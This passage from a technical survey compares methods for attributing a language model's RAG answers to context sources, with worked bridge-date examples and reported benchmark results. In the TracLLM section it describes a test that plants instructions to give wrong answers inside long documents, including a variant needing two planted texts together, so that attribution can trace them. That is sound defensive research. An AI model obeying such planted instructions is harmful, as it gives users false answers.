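The method can compute the Shapley values of this voting game for N tokens in time proportional to N² at most, without running the language model again. It scores a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens.

In the bridge example, the entries for "14" from the notice and the news item would probably match best. In the experiments, only the nearest entry votes. If these two entries are the nearest, either one is enough to win the vote, so each gets a score of 0.5. They would get the same scores even if the model had learned the date in training and used neither passage. The Shapley values are exact for the voting game, but they don't measure how much the language model relied on each passage.

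The results fit this interpretation. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and compared each method's top five sentences with the labeled answer text. TokenShapley had an F1 of 0.417, and ContextCite with 256 ablations had 0.412. On CNN DailyMail, where they removed the chosen sentences and measured the drop in log-probability, ContextCite with 64 ablations did better, with drops of 1.38 for Llama-3 and 1.48 for Mistral, compared with 1.01 and 1.33 for TokenShapley.

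TokenShapley's largest gains, 11% to 23%, were on two datasets in which people had marked the passage supporting particular words. Xiao and colleagues didn't report ContextCite results for these datasets. TokenShapley seems most useful for finding the text that matches a number or name, which is a corroborative task.

### How well the estimates work for retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues tested several of these methods on documents in a RAG prompt, using 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Each question came with ten documents: five that could help answer it, four on the same topic that couldn't, and one that was irrelevant. They used the log-probability of the original answer as the value function and ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

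The first experiment measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced those values. KernelSHAP was the closest, followed by ContextCite. With 100 sampled combinations, both had correlations above 0.95 with the exact values. Their Kendall's tau was above 0.6 on Natural Questions and above 0.7 on BioASQ. A tau of 0.6 means that 36 of the 45 pairs of documents are in the same order and 9 are reversed. Most methods identified the top document about 80% of the time.

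The second experiment asked whether the scores could identify the most damaging removal. For each k from 2 to 5, Nematov and colleagues tried every set of k documents and found the one whose removal lowered the log-probability the most. They then measured what share of this set was among a method's k highest-scoring documents. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

| Method (runs) | Natural Questions, k = 2 | Natural Questions, k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | BioASQ, k = 5 |
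|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley (1,024) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KernelSHAP (100) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite (100) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP (32) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite (32) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TMC-Shapley (32) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out (11) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

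Sampling combinations clearly helps on Natural Questions. Leave-one-out found 57% of the most damaging pair, while the two regression methods found 73% to 75% with 32 runs. At k = 5, leave-one-out was not much better than choosing documents at random.

On BioASQ, however, leave-one-out found 76% of the most damaging pair with only 11 runs, about as much as the regression methods found with 32. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which used scores to decide which text to drop from a prompt, similarly found that leave-one-out was reasonable on a small budget but Shapley values were better when accuracy mattered more.

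Exact Shapley values use the results of all 1,024 combinations, but they still missed about a fifth of the most damaging documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents, since a single number per document can't represent how that document interacts with each of the others. Someone who has run every combination can find the most damaging set directly from the results, without the scores.

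Large differences between the tests may explain why KernelSHAP's small lead over ContextCite seems to contradict the comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. With ten documents and at least 32 runs, KernelSHAP and ContextCite had more results than weights to estimate, so ContextCite's assumption of sparsity gave it little advantage. The first experiment also suited KernelSHAP because it measured agreement with the values KernelSHAP is designed to estimate.

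### Do the axioms justify using Shapley values?

Nematov and colleagues use Shapley values because averaging over all combinations works well in practice. The usual argument is that no other rule satisfies the four axioms, but the researchers write that the axioms generally don't hold in RAG because the log-probability of an answer isn't additive: two documents together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

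This objection seems mistaken, because the axioms are conditions on the scoring rule and don't require the value function to be additive. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) states the additivity axiom as a claim about adding two value functions, not two documents. In the bridge example, A and B together raise f by 0.80, much less than the sum of their separate contributions (0.78 + 0.76), but their Shapley values still satisfy all four axioms.

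The efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the total, can fail when an investigator has to generate new answers instead of computing probabilities. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the same combination appears several times in the calculation, and each new sample may give a different result, so terms that should cancel may not. Reusing one stored result for each combination restores efficiency, but it makes the model look less random than it is. Teacher forcing largely avoids the problem.

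More seriously, the axioms may not describe what an investigator wants to know. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should add up when inputs interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that requiring scores to add up to a fixed total may distort those of correlated inputs.

The total also makes each score depend on how one divides the context. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one input changes the scores of the others, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose the news item appears twice in the bridge prompt and the second copy doesn't affect the probabilities. The notice's Shapley value falls from 0.41 to about 0.29, because the notice is now the first passage with the date in only a third of the orders instead of half.

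Symmetry has to be assumed separately. Lundberg and Lee claimed that it follows from their other conditions, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample. For the bridge passages, a rule that always adds the notice first would give the notice 0.78 and the news item 0.02. The rule satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, and only symmetry rules it out.

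The unequal scores may be preferable. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the newspaper copied its date from the council, this would give the council's notice most of the credit. That might be right for deciding who originally supplied the information, but the model read both passages, and the newspaper's reliance on the council doesn't show which one the model used.

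The null-player axiom guarantees that a source with no influence gets a score of zero, but a source that does have influence can also get zero. In a prompt of two passages, for example, a passage has a Shapley value of zero if it raises f by 0.30 when added first and lowers it by 0.30 when added second. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature that is crucial to a prediction gets zero, while one that is irrelevant by the paper's definition gets the largest score.

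Additivity has the least intuitive support. Kumar and colleagues say that adding two value functions has little meaning in itself, and Naudot and colleagues say that the axiom plays no practical role in their work because they never add any. But it has at least one natural use in RAG. When the value function is the log-probability, additivity ensures that a passage's score for the whole answer equals the sum of its scores for each token, which isn't true for probabilities or logits.

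Even if one accepts all four axioms, a Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any particular removal, because the effect of a single removal is only one of the many terms in the average. Kumar and colleagues make this point about people who want to act on an explanation. For example, deleting the council notice from the prompt would lower the probability of "14 May" only from 0.90 to 0.86, though an administrator who saw the notice's score of 0.41 might expect the answer to change.

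## Reducing the number of model runs

Testing many combinations of sources shows more than removing them one at a time, but each combination needs another model run. The table gives the number of runs for ten passages and for 200 sentences.

| Method | Runs for d sources | d = 10 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 11 | 201 |
| ContextCite | The investigator chooses | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |
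| Shapley values from 20 random orders | About 20(d − 1) | About 180 | About 4,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 1,024 | About 10^60 |

The computation in one run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens in the prompt. If the number of sources doubles, leave-one-out needs twice as many runs on prompts twice as long, so the total computation roughly quadruples.

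### AttriBoT: faster leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of speeding up leave-one-out. The simplest reuses earlier computation. A language model's computation at each token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so if an investigator removes the last of 20 passages, the results for the first 19 still hold. AttriBoT stores these results and recomputes only what follows the removed passage. In theory this halves the total work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

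AttriBoT can also test groups before their members, much as MExGen does. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps those with the largest effects, and then removes one sentence at a time from a context that contains only those paragraphs. With 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, keeping two paragraphs takes 20 runs instead of 50. Half of those runs use short prompts, so the computation falls by a factor of about 4.5.

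This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But shortening the context can change the scores. In the bridge example, if this step kept the council notice (A) and dropped the news item (B), the notice's score would be 0.78 instead of 0.04.

Using a smaller model can save even more computation. The large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family computes the probability of that answer under each ablation. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Mistral 7B, which is from a different family, did somewhat worse. A small model has probably learned fewer facts in training, so it may need a passage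 that the large model could do without.

The investigator can reduce this risk by using the small model only to shortlist sentences, then testing those with the large one. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring the sources took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up lowered average precision by only 10%, but average precision here measures agreement with sentences that people had marked as important. The fast scores agreed less well with the large model's own leave-one-out scores, the comparison that matters for contributive attribution.

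### TracLLM: narrowing down a long context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K texts that contributed most to an answer. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the best K, splits those in half, and repeats until every group contains a single text. With 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and needs six rounds. Scoring the groups with 20 random orders per round takes roughly 1,000 runs, compared with about 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages individually. The later prompts are also shorter because they contain only the remaining groups.

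To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in each long document. Each method then had to find the 100-word passages that contained the instruction. This is a better test of causes than human labels, because the researchers knew where the wrong answer came from. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on stories averaging about 18,000 words:

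| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite with 500 ablations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Testing each passage as the only context was almost as accurate as TracLLM and more than 100 times faster, since any one copy was enough to produce the wrong answer. But when the attack needed two planted texts together, testing passages one at a time found only 14% of the planted passages with GPT-4o-mini, while TracLLM found 95%.

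TracLLM saves more time on longer contexts. With 50 retrieved passages per question, it took 144 seconds instead of 304 and had the same precision of 0.89. At 40,000 words, it was an estimated 18 times faster than the Shapley method, based on a single example.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible texts when the model gives the answer only if all of them are present, and when it gives the answer if and only if at least one is present. The proof assumes that K is at least the number of responsible texts and that the Shapley values for the groups are exact. It doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases, such as an answer that needs a calendar and either of two timetables.

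TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions and then takes the highest score from three methods, so its final scores aren't Shapley values. This makes it better suited to finding sources than to dividing credit among them.

### Choosing each ablation from earlier results

ContextCite draws its ablations at random, without using the results of earlier runs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each result to choose the next ablation. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the problem is like that of a gambler choosing which machines to play while still learning what each one pays.

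Their method, CAMAB, assumes that each source adds a fixed amount to the answer's average log-probability per token. It keeps a probability distribution over these amounts, or weights, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one possible weight for each source from the distribution.
2. Build a prompt from the sources whose drawn weights are positive.
3. Run the model and update the distribution with the result.

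If a source's weight is uncertain, some draws of that weight will be positive and others negative, so the method tests prompts both with and without the source. Sources that clearly help stay in nearly every prompt.

CAMAB needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for similar accuracy. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, removing the three sentences CAMAB ranked highest after 40 runs changed the answer more than removing SHAP's top three after 60. On news summaries, CAMAB had no clear advantage over SHAP. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB can settle on a poor solution, and that SHAP and ContextCite may do better when many runs are possible. CAMAB also has to do its runs one after another, whereas random ablations can run in parallel, so fewer runs don't always take less time.

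The assumption of fixed weights is a problem in the bridge example. Once both the notice and the news item appear helpful, the method will usually keep both in the prompt, so it will rarely measure how much one matters when the other is absent.

### AT2: learning to predict the effects of ablations

When many people use the same model, it may be worth paying once for a method that makes every later attribution cheap. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, predicts the effects of ablations from the model's attention weights. These show how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token while the model writes the answer. A plain average over all heads is unreliable, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each one:

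score of source s = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from the answer to s in head h).

The researchers fitted the coefficients θ_h on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs. AT2 can then score the sources for a new answer in less than half the time one run takes, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Including training, AT2 takes less computation than running 32 ablations per answer after about 2,000 answers.

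On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each answer with many ablations. It worked about equally well when trained on general instructions instead of the test task. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to regions of an image.

AT2 assumes that the relationship between attention and influence carries over from its training examples to new ones. It also adds up the influence of separate tokens, so it can't represent a pair of tokens that matter only together. Its training ablations hide about half of the individual tokens, which raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs. AT2 scores the sources of a new answer without removing anything from the context, so its scores are predictions of the effect of removal.

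### Cluster Shapley: treating similar documents as one

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose paying authors according to how much their documents add to a summary. Their method, Cluster Shapley, uses embeddings to group similar documents, computes Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members. With eight documents in three groups, the number of non-empty combinations falls from 255 to seven.

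In the bridge example, the notice and the news item would share their group's value of 0.80 equally. Each would get 0.40, only 0.01 away from its exact Shapley value.

The method assumes that documents with similar text make similar contributions. But embeddings can miss a changed date, so a notice that gives 14 May and a blog post that gives 21 May might end up in the same group and get equal credit. Making the groups smaller reduces this risk but requires more runs.

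Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 48 queries about Amazon products, each with eight reviews. It needed significantly fewer evaluations than random orders or KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Simpler payment rules were much less accurate. Equal shares differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and shares based on relevance by more than 30%. The values in this test measure how much a review added to the summary's usefulness, not how much it raised the probability of the original wording.

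### MaxShapley: a simpler value function

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid ablations altogether. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then

U(S) = Σ_j w_j × max_{i in S} v_ij,

where v_ij is source i's rating for point j and w_j is the importance of that point. Only the best source in the set counts for each point. This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute by sorting the ratings.

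Suppose the bridge answer has one key point, with ratings of 1.0 for the notice, 0.9 for the news item and 0 for the history. The notice and the news item share the first 0.9 equally, and the notice alone gets the remaining 0.1. The notice therefore scores 0.55, the news item 0.45 and the history 0. Once the ratings are available, calculating these scores requires no more model calls.

On three question-answering datasets, MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from the judged quality of new answers. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.5 with the rankings from exact values. The sources it chose overlapped with those people had marked as relevant, with a Jaccard index above 0.85.

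The method takes little compute because it never runs the answering model with a source removed. Its scores would therefore be the same if the model had ignored the context and answered from its training. Although the calculation uses Shapley values, this is corroborative attribution, which measures whether sources support an answer rather than whether the model used them. The formula can also undervalue sources that support a point only in combination, because it counts only the best single rating.

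### Sketching: a limit on the number of runs

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token without removing them one by one. The result concerns how many runs leave-one-out needs in principle.

The method first allows a token to be partly removed. Each token has a weight w from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and the calculation multiplies the token's share of attention by 1 − w, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The investigator can then measure how quickly the answer's log-probability starts to change as a token's weight rises from 0. A backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives this rate for every token at once.

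If the log-probability changed in a straight line, the slope would equal the effect of removing the token completely. Usually it curves. Suppose the slope predicts a fall of 0.5 but removing the token causes a fall of 2.0. The missing 1.5 comes from the higher-order terms of a Taylor series:

effect of removal = slope + second-order term + third-order term + …

Because tokens interact, a prompt of n tokens has about n² second-order terms and n³ third-order terms. To avoid computing them all, the algorithm calculates how the slopes would respond if all the weights changed together in a random direction. It repeats this measurement, called a "sketch", for many random directions and combines the results so that the effects of other tokens tend to cancel out. For the tokens whose estimates look least certain, it performs the removal directly.

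The guarantee requires *stability*, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If T_r contains all the terms of order r, the proof needs

‖T_r‖ ≤ α / 4^r,

where ‖T_r‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The constant α must not grow with the length of the prompt. Under this condition, the number of runs needed to keep every error below about εα, with a fixed high probability, grows in proportion to

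√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

Halving the allowed error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens, so a longer prompt doesn't require more runs, though each run is slower.

However, the constants in the proof are so large that keeping every error below α/16 with 99% probability takes about 19,500 runs. The guarantee therefore saves runs only for prompts longer than about 19,500 tokens. Smaller constants may work in practice.

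Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any method that learns about the model only by choosing weights and receiving the log-probability, its slopes and their higher-order changes in a chosen direction. To guarantee the same accuracy for every stable function, such a method needs a number of runs that grows at the same rate, unless direct removal takes fewer. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms. Each run gives mixtures of these terms, and too few mixtures leave the individual terms uncertain. A method could still need fewer runs by using some other property of language models, such as the tendency for only a few sentences to matter.

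The experiment used a much smaller prompt than those the theory is meant for. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turned when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer. They faded whole items instead of tokens, tested the seventh directly because it had the steepest slope, and used eight sketches per trial for the other 11. The estimated size of the terms decreased from the first order to the fourth, which is consistent with stability, but this measurement left out the seventh item, which mattered most. Removing each item directly would have taken only 12 runs, and they call their experiments "extremely minimal".

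Even a perfect version of this algorithm would give the council notice a score of only 0.04 in the bridge example, because the algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores.

### What access each method needs

Some of these methods require running the model oneself, while others work through an ordinary interface that returns text and sometimes probabilities.

| Method | What it needs from the answering model |
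|---|---|
| AttriBoT, reusing computation | Stored internal results |
| AttriBoT, testing groups | Probabilities for supplied text |
| AttriBoT, smaller stand-in | The original answer, plus access to a similar smaller model |
| TracLLM | Probabilities for supplied text, or new answers |
| CAMAB | Probabilities for supplied text |
| AT2 | Attention weights |
| Cluster Shapley | New answers and a way to score them |
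| MaxShapley | The original answer |
| Sketching | Control over attention, and slopes from backward passes |

When probabilities are unavailable, TracLLM compares each new answer with the original using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences they share. A paraphrase can therefore count as a change even when the meaning is the same.

MaxShapley and the smaller stand-in work with almost any service because they need only the original answer. For the same reason, neither can detect that the answering model ignored its sources. An investigator who can send new prompts to that model can check for this by removing the highest-scoring sources and asking the question again.

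## Sources that repeat or depend on each other

Removing either the council notice or the news item barely changes the answer, because the other still gives the date. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has two causes, each of which would have been enough by itself.

Overdetermination is common in RAG because a retriever selects passages for their relevance to one question, so the passages tend to overlap. Randl and colleagues, who score documents with Shapley values, acknowledge that this overlap makes it unrealistic to treat the documents as independent.

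### The same problem in philosophy

Leave-one-out applies what lawyers call the but-for test. It checks whether the model would have given this answer without the notice. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his starting point, that a cause is "something that makes a difference".

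Halpern and Pearl (2008) describe a case in *Causes and Explanations* where the but-for test fails. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one match had been dropped, so by the test neither match caused the fire.

Their remedy is to test one cause while holding the other absent. If the second arsonist had dropped nothing, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. In simplified form, their definition has three conditions:

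1. The suspected cause and the effect both occurred.
2. There is some change to the other circumstances under which removing the suspected cause removes the effect. While the suspected cause is present, that change must leave the effect in place.
3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary. "Dropping a match and sneezing" doesn't count.

To test the notice this way, the investigator first leaves the news item out of the prompt. Removing the notice as well then lowers the probability of "14 May" from 0.88 to 0.10, so the notice is a cause. The news item passes the same test, but the history of the bridge fails it whatever else is in the prompt. Similarly, Shapley values and ContextCite's weights average a source's effect over prompts in which other sources are absent.

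However, Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't distinguish a forest that burns if either match falls from one that burns only if both fall. It counts each match as a cause in both cases.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition so that we can hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. The second match did fall, so we can no longer suppose that it didn't. When either match is enough, the cause is now the pair, and each match is only "part of" a cause. When both are necessary, each match is a cause in its own right.

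*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) quantifies this distinction with a measure of responsibility that Halpern proposed. The measure is 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of circumstances that one has to hold fixed. If lightning and an arsonist each start a fire that would have been enough to burn down a forest, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the forest burns only with both, each has a responsibility of 1.

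### Passages that work only together

A model can also need two or more retrieved passages together to answer a question. Suppose someone asks, "When does the bridge that Ada Marsh designed reopen?" One passage is a profile of Marsh that lists the Harrow Bridge as her work. The other is a timetable with reopening dates for eight bridges, including 14 May for the Harrow Bridge. The model can identify the bridge from the profile alone, but it has to guess the date. If it has only the timetable, it has to guess which bridge Marsh designed.

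The table compares invented probabilities of "14 May" for this question with those for the original one.

| Passages in the prompt | Original question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the notice, or only the profile | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Only the news item, or only the timetable | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These probabilities give the following scores:

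| Score | Notice | News item | Profile | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding it when the other is absent | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Shapley value (approximate) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The Shapley values are almost the same for both questions, even though deleting the notice would barely affect the answer and deleting the profile would nearly always eliminate it. With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it, and the average of 0.78 and 0.04 is close to the average of 0.02 and 0.75.

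ContextCite has the same problem. Without its penalty on large weights, it gives 2.29 and 2.11 to the notice and the news item, and 2.07 and 2.33 to the profile and the timetable. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two questions, but its scores for the notice and the news item are so low that an investigator might conclude that the answer didn't come from the context.

### Interaction terms

An *interaction term* measures whether two sources do more or less together than their separate effects would suggest:

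interaction = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

For the original question, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.86 + 0.10 = −0.74, and for the two-step question it is 0.90 − 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.10 = +0.73. A negative value means the passages can replace each other, at least in this example, and a positive value means they need each other. The interaction also equals a passage's leave-one-out score minus its effect when the other passage is absent. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

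With more than two sources, the interaction between a pair can depend on what else is in the prompt. *MultiSHAP* (2025), a method for models that read both images and text, averages the interaction over every combination of the other parts of the input, which gives the Shapley interaction index. Its version includes a factor of one half, so the notice and the news item would score −0.37.

The averaging matters when a fact appears three times. Suppose any one of three passages is enough to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. If the third passage is always in the prompt, the interaction between the other two is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.90 = 0. An investigator who tests pairs only against the full context will therefore find no interaction. If the third passage is absent, the interaction is −0.80. Without the factor of one half, the index averages the two cases and gives −0.40.

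A question can also combine both patterns. If the two-step question came with one profile and two identical timetables, the model would need the profile and either timetable. Suppose the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90 when the model has the profile and at least one timetable, and otherwise stays at 0.10. The profile's Shapley value is then 0.53 and each timetable's is 0.13, so the profile appears to matter four times as much as either timetable. The interaction index is +0.40 for the profile with either timetable, which shows that they depend on each other, and −0.40 for the two timetables, which shows that they repeat each other.

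A negative interaction can indicate repetition, but *MultiSHAP* notes that it can also indicate conflict. Suppose a travel blog gives 21 May, and the probability of "14 May" is 0.55 with the notice and the blog, 0.88 with only the notice, 0.02 with only the blog and 0.10 with neither. The interaction is −0.25. It reflects conflict because, without the notice, the blog lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.02, whereas the news item, which repeats the notice, would raise it to 0.86.

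The interaction between two passages also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-probabilities. Suppose a question has two unrelated parts, each with its own passage, and the model gets each part right with probability 0.9 if it has the passage and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then 0.81 with both passages, 0.09 with only one and 0.01 with neither. The interaction is +0.64 on the probability scale, as though each passage depended on the other. It is zero on the log-probability scale, which is consistent with each passage supplying a separate part of the answer.

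The main drawback is the number of pairs. Ten passages form only 45 pairs, but 200 sentences form 19,900. An investigator can limit the calculation to the highest-scoring sources, provided the scores don't come from leave-one-out, which would exclude repeated sources by giving them low scores.

Someone who has already run ContextCite can use the errors of its linear surrogate model as a rough indication of whether sources repeat or depend on each other, without further runs. With both passages present, the true probability is 0.90 for both the original question and the two-step question. The surrogate overestimates it at 0.96 for the original question and underestimates it at 0.78 for the two-step question.

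### Attribution scores for repeated and jointly needed documents

Nematov and colleagues tested how attribution methods handle these cases in their third experiment. They wrote questions about fictional places and people, so that the models couldn't answer from their training. There were 20 questions for each of three scenarios:

- Two near-duplicate documents each contain the answer.
- Two documents each contain a different part of the answer.
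- Two documents give the answer only together, as in the two-step question.

Each question came with ten documents, with the two relevant ones first and the eight irrelevant ones after them. Nematov and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping the two relevant documents the second time.

When documents were duplicates, the one that came first received more credit. For a question about the traditional greeting in "Blimpton", the two relevant documents described the same greeting in different words, and swapping their order changed which one scored higher. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias.

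The order of the documents probably affected the scores by changing the answer's wording. The model wrote "touching elbows while saying", a phrase from A, when A came first, and "the elbow-touch greeting", B's wording, when B came first. The scores measure the log-probability of the answer's exact wording, so removing the document that supplied it lowers that probability more.

How the scores are calculated supports this explanation. A's Shapley value exceeds B's only if the answer is more probable, on average, in prompts with A but not B than in prompts with B but not A. In all these prompts the remaining duplicate is at the front, so neither has a positional advantage. The higher score therefore seems to reflect whose phrasing the model copied, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that document for the fact.

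When two documents each supplied part of the answer, the methods correctly ranked both above the others. But Nematov and colleagues point out that the scores looked much like those for duplicates, with one document high and the other slightly lower, so an investigator can't tell the two situations apart from the scores. Their printed example is a weak test, because the question asks which two functions a magical loom performs and the model's answer says only that it performs two functions.

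When a question required both documents, the one that stated the final answer scored higher than the one needed to reach it. For example, one question asked for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Vael's salary. Every method scored B higher, whichever document came first. Average scores across the scenario's questions showed the same pattern for all three models tested.

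Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underestimate A, because an ideal method would score both documents highly. But the scores may be accurate. Under the comparison used for the duplicates, B scores higher than A when the answer is more probable with B alone than with A alone. This could be the case here because B contains most of the answer's wording and describes Vael as one of the highest earners, so a model could guess that Vael is the actor in question.

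The same thing would happen in the bridge example if the model were good at guessing which bridge Marsh designed. If the probability with only the timetable were 0.60 instead of 0.15, the Shapley values would be 0.16 for the profile and 0.64 for the timetable. The profile would have less effect on this model's answer, even though a careful reader would still need it to justify the answer.

Nematov and colleagues report averages only for the jointly needed documents. For the other two scenarios they describe the pattern and illustrate it with one question each, all with Mistral-7B.

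### Repeated facts in different documents

Two documents that contain the same fact may not be equally useful to a model. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models up to five documents about fictional events. Each document alone had been enough for GPT-4o to answer the question. The documents were exact copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or separately written texts from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post.

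With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers was 0.726 with one document. It was 0.721 with five copies and 0.716 with five paraphrases, but 0.878 with five documents from different genres. With the other models too, copies and paraphrases rarely made a significant difference, while documents from other genres always helped.

Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity itself rather than to better information. When they repeated the test on 252 questions for which no document contained the exact answer, the score still rose from 0.417 to 0.647.

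They don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that some genres were much easier for the models to use. Llama-3.1-8B was right 84.6% of the time when its only document was an encyclopedia entry, and 61.9% of the time when it was a social media post. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry, which could account for most of the gain.

A document that is sufficient for GPT-4o to answer a question may not be sufficient for a smaller model. Grouping passages because they contain the same fact may therefore hide a difference between them. If a model can extract a date from a council notice but not from a rambling social media post, the notice is necessary for the answer even though the post repeats the date.

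Repetition can also matter more when sources disagree. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a claim word for word made models more likely to side with it. In the bridge example, the news item adds almost nothing to the notice, but it might determine the answer if the prompt also contained a blog that gave 21 May.

### How often documents repeat a fact

The most detailed measurements of repetition are in *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studies long documents with text, tables and charts. Benchmarks for such documents usually mark only one place where each answer appears. In one report, the answer to a question about political "mudslinging" is 92%. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7, but 92% also appears in the text on that page, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

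Yuan and colleagues examined 420 questions from two benchmarks. They split each question into the facts needed to answer it and looked for every region of the document that was enough on its own to establish each fact. They counted a region as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" was not a strict copy of "33%".

In MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents had a median length of 28 pages, 19.5% of the 154 usable test questions had a strict copy outside the marked region. Each question in MMDocRAG comes with 15 retrieved candidates. In 28.1% of questions, an unmarked candidate supplied a necessary fact by itself. In 52%, at least two candidates supported the same fact, counting marked candidates that repeat each other.

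These rates are probably too low. An AI model, Claude, did the labeling, and two people independently checked 60 of the questions. They agreed with nearly all the copies Claude had found, but for each benchmark, both people found copies in two of the 15 questions Claude had labeled as having none. Correcting for this raises the rates to 30–33% and 34–36%. The correction is rough because it depends on so few questions.

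Copies were most common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions, and rare in tutorial slides, where they affected one of 24. In just over half of the MMLongBench-Doc test questions with copies, a copy was in a different form from the original, typically a sentence restating a number from a chart. These pairs are a problem for methods that group sources by text similarity, such as the grouping step in Saha Roy and colleagues' RAGONITE and Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley method.

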